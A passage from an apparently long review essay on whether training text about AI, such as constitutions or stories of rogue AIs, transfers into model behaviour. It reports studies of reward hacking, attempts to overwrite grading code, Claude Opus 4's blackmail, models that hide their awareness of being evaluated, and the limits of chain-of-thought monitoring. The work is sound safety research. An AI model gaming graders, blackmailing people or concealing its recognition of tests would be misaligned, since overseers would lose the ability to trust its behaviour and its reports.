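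Performance on other tasks was less reliable. Models could write down most of the simple arithmetic functions they had learned from input-output examples but struggled with more complicated ones. When the examples mixed two unnamed functions, GPT-3.5 identified the pair more often than chance but still did poorly. Treutlein and colleagues describe performance as variable and sensitive to prompts, especially on tasks like this one.

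In another task, each model saw single flips of a coin that came up heads either 70 or 80 percent of the time, and then had to state the coin's bias. The models were not very accurate. But the team could tell which coin a model had been trained on from the probability it gave to "0.8", for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. With only one model per coin, it would have been hard to tell such a faint effect from chance.

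GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that compared them. On three of the four, it was no better at the training task, so its advantage there came from drawing the inference. The comparison can't isolate the effect of model size, because the two models may also differ in design and in how OpenAI finetunes them. One task gave similar results on Llama 3.

The functions are also an exception to the reversal curse. Models trained only to predict outputs from inputs could give the input for a stated output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this works because the functions are simple and the models learned to invert them in pretraining, whereas the link between an invented name and an invented film is arbitrary.

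Model size matters in the shipping experiments too, but the effect does not grow steadily with size. The table shows how often three sizes of Gemma 3 followed the charter after training on 50 million tokens of documents and ambiguous examples.

| Gemma 3 model | Control | Read about the charter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 9% | 12% |
| 12 billion parameters | 22% | 65% |
| 27 billion parameters | 26% | 62% |

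The effect appears somewhere between 4 and 12 billion parameters and is no larger at 27 billion. Baines and colleagues describe the smallest model as unaffected at every amount of text, but one of their results doesn't fit that description. After 164 examples that favored the charter, the copy trained on 50 million tokens of charter documents followed it 26 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for its control. The documents may have made the charter easier to learn, or the gap may be due to chance, and it isn't possible to tell which from a single run.

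Among the older failures, the reversal curse and the difficulty with two-hop questions have both recurred on models from 2025 and 2026.

### Repeating the cheese experiment

Baines and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' cheese experiment on six open models. For each model, they trained versions with affordability documents, America documents or neither, and finetuned each version with and without the cheese transcripts.

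This design separates two effects that the original comparison could confuse. Documents that praise America may simply make a model more favorable to America, which needs no cheese transcripts. The more interesting claim is that the documents change what the model learns from the transcripts. If *T* is the model's score for the trait, that part is

$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{transcripts only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}}.$$

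In an invented example, a model scores 0.40 with neither kind of training, 0.50 with documents only, 0.45 with transcripts only and 0.70 with both. The combination therefore adds 0.70 − 0.45 − 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.15 beyond what the two kinds of training add separately. The six real models had the following values.

| Model | Affordability documents | America documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
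| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Six of the 12 values are clearly above zero by the team's 95 percent intervals, one is marginal, and five are not distinguishable from zero. The intervals come from single training runs, so they understate the uncertainty about the recipe. All six America values are positive, which would happen once in 64 tries if each model's sign were random, while the affordability values are split three to three. The models that responded most to one set of documents did not respond to the other, so no model is more receptive in general.

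Baines and colleagues call these effects small and inconsistent. Some of the difference from the original results could come from how the replication was done, since Li and colleagues had not released all of their data and scoring code.

Another result from the same project held up much better. In the original study, training Qwen2.5 32B on documents about a model's specification and then on examples of following it cut the rate of harmful actions in agentic tests to about 5 percent, against 48 percent for training on the examples alone. Baines and colleagues retrained both versions and measured 6 and 44 percent. They also retrained the version of Qwen3 32B that was trained on the documents, and its rate was less than a percentage point from the released model's. The effect seems large enough to survive a change of seed.

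The finding that this protection withstands contradictory examples did not replicate. When 2 percent of the examples broke the specification, the Qwen2.5 model trained on the documents took harmful actions 31 percent of the time. At 20 percent, that rate rose to 67 percent, the same as for the model without any of this training. Qwen3 declined more slowly and reached its own baseline only when 80 percent of the examples broke the specification. The original chart looked flatter because it put the starting rate at about 50 percent, so close to the baseline that the model had little room to get worse. Another chart in the same paper gives 5 percent for the same condition.

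### Training that damages the model

Training can also cause unintended damage to a model, which a tester may mistake for an effect of the documents. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal June 2026 note from the Arcadia Alignment team behind the shipping experiments, looked for such damage in three public collections of "model organisms", including AuditBench. Model organisms are models trained to have a particular character or flaw so that researchers can study it.

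Most of the AuditBench models still did about as well as the original models on a general knowledge test, but almost all expressed less consistent preferences, and many followed instructions less precisely. One model, built on a Qwen reasoning model, used its reasoning format correctly only 56 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the original.

The finding most relevant to transfer is that models sometimes bring up their training documents unprompted. The team collected 18,584 replies from Qwen models that AuditBench's developers had trained on documents about the fictional PRISM-4. The prompts did not mention PRISM-4, but 15.2 percent of the replies referred to it or to its fictional maker. In a sample of those that did, 41 percent had no connection to the prompt. One model, given only the words "Imagine a world", began describing PRISM-4's opaque answers. A tester who measures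 transfer by how often a model mentions a described trait would count some of these mentions.

Several commenters thought the note overstated the damage. One of AuditBench's developers replied that they had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, in a new format, and had based their main results on Llama models. Another commenter argued that a model trained to speak poetically should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. On that view, the models are working as intended, but their training is too obvious.

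The shipping models have milder forms of the same problem. Compared with the original GLM-4.5-Air, the midtrained versions had less consistent preferences and refused harmless requests somewhat more often, although their general knowledge hardly changed. Damage can also distort a score directly. When the team replaced 164 of the ambiguous examples with ones that favored profit, the GLM-4.5-Air copy that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 62 percent of the time instead of 92. The other 38 percent of its answers were unreadable, and every readable one chose the cheapest crew, so the drop is not evidence that the model lost the motive.

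### Replications that fail and results that stay unpublished

A failed replication does not always mean that the original result was wrong. Jose and Stastny cite Golechha and colleagues (2026), who trained models to reward hack and found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny found a clear benefit in their own environment, as an earlier team had. No one has identified the reason for the difference, which concerns prompts rather than documents.

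Unpublished results are harder to assess, because a team that sees no transfer will often rewrite its documents and try again before publishing. We know about the Gemini team's weeks without a positive result only because the team described them. No one knows how many similar efforts ended without a paper, but they matter because a published success could be due to chance. If a team tries ten recipes that do nothing, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of looking successful, there is about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one will.

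Teams also adjust the tests themselves. Treutlein and colleagues chose their tasks to demonstrate that models can draw such inferences, and wrote most of the training examples as Python code because that had worked better in early trials. Baines and colleagues widened the price differences between crews until models reliably picked the cheapest one. Such choices are reasonable for showing that an effect can occur, but the size of the effect is then a poor guide to what another setup would produce. A team can correct for this by settling on a recipe, training models with new seeds and reporting all the results, including those that show no effect.

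## What weak transfer means for AI safety

Developers write only a small part of the text about AI that their models are trained on. Pretraining data also includes novels about murderous computers, papers on how laboratories test models for deception, and forum threads on evading those tests. Tice and colleagues removed such text for one of their experiments, using a blocklist that flagged 9.3 percent of 500 billion tokens, or about 46 billion. The list was broad, so much of the flagged text may mention AI only in passing. Still, it contained more than 100 times as many tokens as the documents about Claude's constitution that Kutasov and colleagues used.

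If descriptions hardly change behavior, most of this text does little harm, and most of what developers write about their models does little good.

### What weak transfer would protect against

One fear is self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model trained on text about dangerous AIs comes to behave like them. Weak transfer would make this less likely, and some of the evidence is reassuring. When Tice and colleagues added documents about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining, misaligned choices rose by only 6 points. In OpenAI's experiment, a model trained on such documents did no worse on chat tests than a model trained without them, and no worse on average on agentic tests.

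But Tice and colleagues also found ways of adding bad documents that left models more misaligned even after post-training. Kutasov and colleagues believe that pretraining text helped cause a real failure, the blackmail by Claude Opus 4. They think Anthropic's safety training left a gap, since nearly all of it consisted of chat without tools. They considered this more likely than the safety training having rewarded such behavior by accident, or the behavior having spread from another part of training. They suggest that in a situation the safety training didn't cover, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in stories do. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, with no other change, made misbehavior significantly rarer.

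If training on stories about well-behaved AI improves a model's behavior, that doesn't prove that stories about badly behaved AI had harmed it, since the good stories could help even if the bad ones did no damage. If the bad stories did cause harm, though, descriptions from earlier training matter most in situations that later training doesn't cover.

Training data also includes descriptions of how models are tested. Berglund and colleagues call a model situationally aware if it knows in detail how developers build and test models like it, can recognize which stage it is in, and applies this knowledge to itself. They illustrate failure of the last condition with an amnesiac Brad Pitt, who reads that the actor Brad Pitt needs daily medication but doesn't look for any because he doesn't know he is Brad Pitt. A model could likewise learn how an automated scorer works and which phrases fool it,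 but not use those phrases when the scorer judges its own answers. Weak transfer would keep many models from applying what they know about testing to themselves.

Weak transfer only partly protects against models using what they have read about safety tests. Berglund and colleagues point out that a prompt that names the test or its source makes the relevant paper easy to recall. Well-known tests also appear in many papers, posts and news stories, and similar variety made facts usable in the experiments with invented biographies. Variety may have the same effect for safety tests, but this is an inference from the biography results.

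### Reasoning that people can read

Balesni and colleagues' argument for monitoring is that if a model can't combine even two facts without writing, the much longer reasoning needed to cause serious harm may also have to appear in writing, where people or other models can check it. Developers already rely on such checks. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) says that system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI report how often models mention being tested, which developers usually measure by having a language model search the written reasoning. OpenAI's March 2026 experiment also used a second model to search chains of thought for deception.

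*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) supports the argument for models with up to 14 billion parameters. It tested whether editing a model's written steps changes its answer. On problems too long for the models to solve internally, larger models followed the edits more consistently and almost never silently corrected them. The largest models had already reached the top of the scale, so the data can't show whether reliance falls once a model can do long chains internally. GPT-6 Astra's success on questions that chain several well-known facts suggests that this ability is growing.

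Balesni and colleagues warn against basing the argument on their null result, since it did not hold when one of the facts came from pretraining. A model attempting sabotage would mostly need facts that are common in pretraining text, such as how file permissions work. The researchers recommend testing monitoring directly, by giving an agent a harmful task and checking whether a second model catches it by reading the agent's written reasoning.

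The argument also covers only harm that requires several steps of reasoning. A model that has drifted into a bad habit, such as always choosing the cheapest crew, can act on it without writing out any reasoning.

### What weak transfer would take away

Anthropic gives *Claude's Constitution* a crucial role in training and warns in it that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the document's ideals. A constitution is most useful in situations that demonstrations don't cover. Baines and colleagues found that transfer was weak in those situations, and weaker when they removed worked cases from the training documents. They conclude that the public evidence doesn't justify confidence that midtraining can solve the core difficulties of aligning powerful AI systems.

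The best reply comes from Li and colleagues, who argue that documents and examples serve different purposes. In their experiments, training on both reduced harmful actions far more than training on either alone. A Qwen2.5 model trained on the documents needed about a fortieth as many examples to match one that wasn't. But a Qwen3 model trained without the documents caught up when it had enough examples with written reasoning, and harmful actions fell close to zero with or without the documents. Li and colleagues accept that the documents' advantage might disappear after heavy reasoning training, although by then the test was too easy to show whether it had. Each of these comparisons rests on one training run.

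A model may also state one set of principles and act on another. Baines and colleagues' models endorsed the shipping charter in conversation whether or not they followed it in their work. The team compares this with an Anthropic model trained to seek reward, which took destructive actions to get it but looked like an ordinary model in chat tests. Interviews with a model are therefore weak evidence that a constitution influences its behavior.

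Writing principles in more detail or explaining the values behind them may help. Li and colleagues measured how often a model reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this in 20 percent of cases when its specification contained only rules, 12 percent when it broke the rules into detailed subrules, and 2 percent when it explained the values behind them. For Qwen3, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 percent. Khursheed and colleagues found no such benefit from giving reasons once training rewarded harmful answers.

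Another problem is that implanting a belief for safety can fail in a way that belief tests miss. Jose and Stastny hoped for a method that would also work on models capable enough to resist correction, but their model passed the belief tests and still generalized badly from learning to reward hack. It would have been less dangerous if the tests had shown no belief, because a developer would then have looked for another safeguard.

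### Why the good half doesn't come alone

A constitution and a horror story go through the same training procedure, which adjusts the weights to predict each next token and doesn't mark one text as a company's wishes and the other as fiction. If descriptions transfer too weakly for stories about rogue AIs to be dangerous, a constitution should also have little effect. Anyone who expects a constitution to guide a model in new situations should expect papers about evading tests to influence its behavior there too.

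The researchers cited here each argue for one part of this, and combining the parts is an inference. Two studies come close to testing the combined claim because they trained models on both kinds of text. OpenAI found that good and bad documents both lost most of their distinct effect outside the dilemmas they resembled. Baines and colleagues found that the same small number of contrary examples weakened both the charter and the profit motive.

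Even if helpful and harmful training text transferred equally weakly, this would limit the benefits of the helpful text more than the risks of the harmful text. A safety rule has to hold nearly every time, whereas a harmful act may need to happen only once. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, documents about a reward-hacking Claude raised attempts to overwrite grading code from 0.02 to 0.09 percent of cases. In a million such tasks, that would mean about 900 attempts instead of 200. A constitution that changed behavior by the same 0.07 percentage points would be useless. However, the totals are extrapolated from very rare events, and more realistic post-training removed most of the effect.

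### What could make the two halves unequal

Documents that agree with what a model already expects may transfer better than documents that oppose it. Jose and Stastny propose this for associations, and Slocum and colleagues found that claims the model considered more plausible beforehand were easier to implant. The shipping experiments fit this pattern. The control leaned toward profit, and the effects of documents about profit withstood contrary examples better than the effects of documents about the charter.

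It is less clear which side this favors. If pretraining has taught models that AIs scheme, stories about scheming have the advantage. Yet Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs changed models' choices much more than their documents about bad AIs. Pretraining probably also supports some principles in a constitution more than others. Human writing contains many reasons to be honest, but far fewer reasons for a machine to accept being switched off. A developer could check this by measuring how plausible a model finds each principle before training, as Slocum and colleagues did for facts. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for a constitution.

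Weak transfer could also become less reassuring as models get larger. Berglund and colleagues found that larger models were better at acting on descriptions, which made them worry about situational awareness. If transfer keeps improving, models will start to use information about their tests from training data at the same time as constitutions start to work. The harmful effect might even come first, since pretraining contains far more text about AI than developers add later, and models are trained on it sooner. That is speculation, and the evidence on scale is mixed. Meinke and Evans saw little change between the smallest GPT-3 model they tested and the one with 175 billion parameters, and the charter's effect was no larger at 27 billion parameters than at 12 billion. Developers can also add their own descriptions to pretraining. When Tice and colleagues did this, the descriptions made up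 about 1 percent of the text, and average scores on seven capability benchmarks fell by at most 4 points.

Reinforcement learning can enlarge a small effect of training documents, whether helpful or harmful. When Berglund and colleagues rewarded a model for replying in German, its occasional German replies became standard, but only if it had read that Pangolin speaks German. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about the constitution and rewards for harmlessness reinforced each other. Faulty rewards can enlarge harmful effects. Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that described the loopholes in their programming tasks and approved of using them, and nearly every model was cheating within 10 to 15 of the 24 training steps. Whether reinforcement learning enlarges a helpful effect or a harmful one therefore depends on whether the rewards agree with the constitution. Kutasov and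 colleagues say developers still need a way to ensure this agreement.

### When documents help a model recognize a test

Documents about AI safety often describe tests, and OpenAI suspected that training on its documents might have made models better at recognizing when they are being tested. It also said the documents might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, but it measured neither effect. If models do get better at recognizing tests, a developer could mistake that for transfer of good values.

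Donnelly and colleagues showed that a model can recognize that it is being evaluated and act on this while saying little about it. They trained the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on about 90 million tokens of documents about X100, a fictional family of models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. After this training, Qwen3.5 produced the sign but usually reasoned at length about whether it was being tested. The team then trained it on edited examples without that reasoning.

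The prompts in the table tell the finished model that it belongs to the X100 family.

| Test | Answers with the sign | Same, when also told it is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge exam (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Requests for harmful help (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Agentic misalignment scenarios | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Ordinary user conversations | 14.8% | 62.1% |

On the exam, the model's reasoning included a remark that the question looked like a test 17 percent of the time, compared with 34.5 percent for the original Qwen. The team tried three families of methods for detecting this recognition from the model's activations, and none worked reliably.

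The model mostly recognized questions that look like exams, and it almost never produced the sign in the blackmail-style scenarios that safety researchers use. The documents taught it what to do when it recognized a test, but its ability to recognize tests came largely from the original model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that documents about AI make models better at spotting tests, though OpenAI suspects they might.

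A low rate of written suspicion is poor evidence that a model can't recognize evaluations. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute tests of Anthropic's Claude models. When asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 detected 12.5 percent of evaluations and Opus 4.6 detected 45.5 percent. But the share of interactions in which the models raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent for Opus 4.6.

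Models' ability to recognize tests confounds the successes more than the failures. Kutasov and colleagues' models couldn't have read about the blackmail scenario in pretraining, but they could still have noticed that it looked staged. Comparing models trained on documents about good AIs with models trained on documents about bad AIs removes part of this problem, since both kinds of document describe tests. Testing models on situations from real use removes more of it. OpenAI's deception test used actual ChatGPT conversations, and models trained on good-AI and bad-AI documents scored about the same on it.
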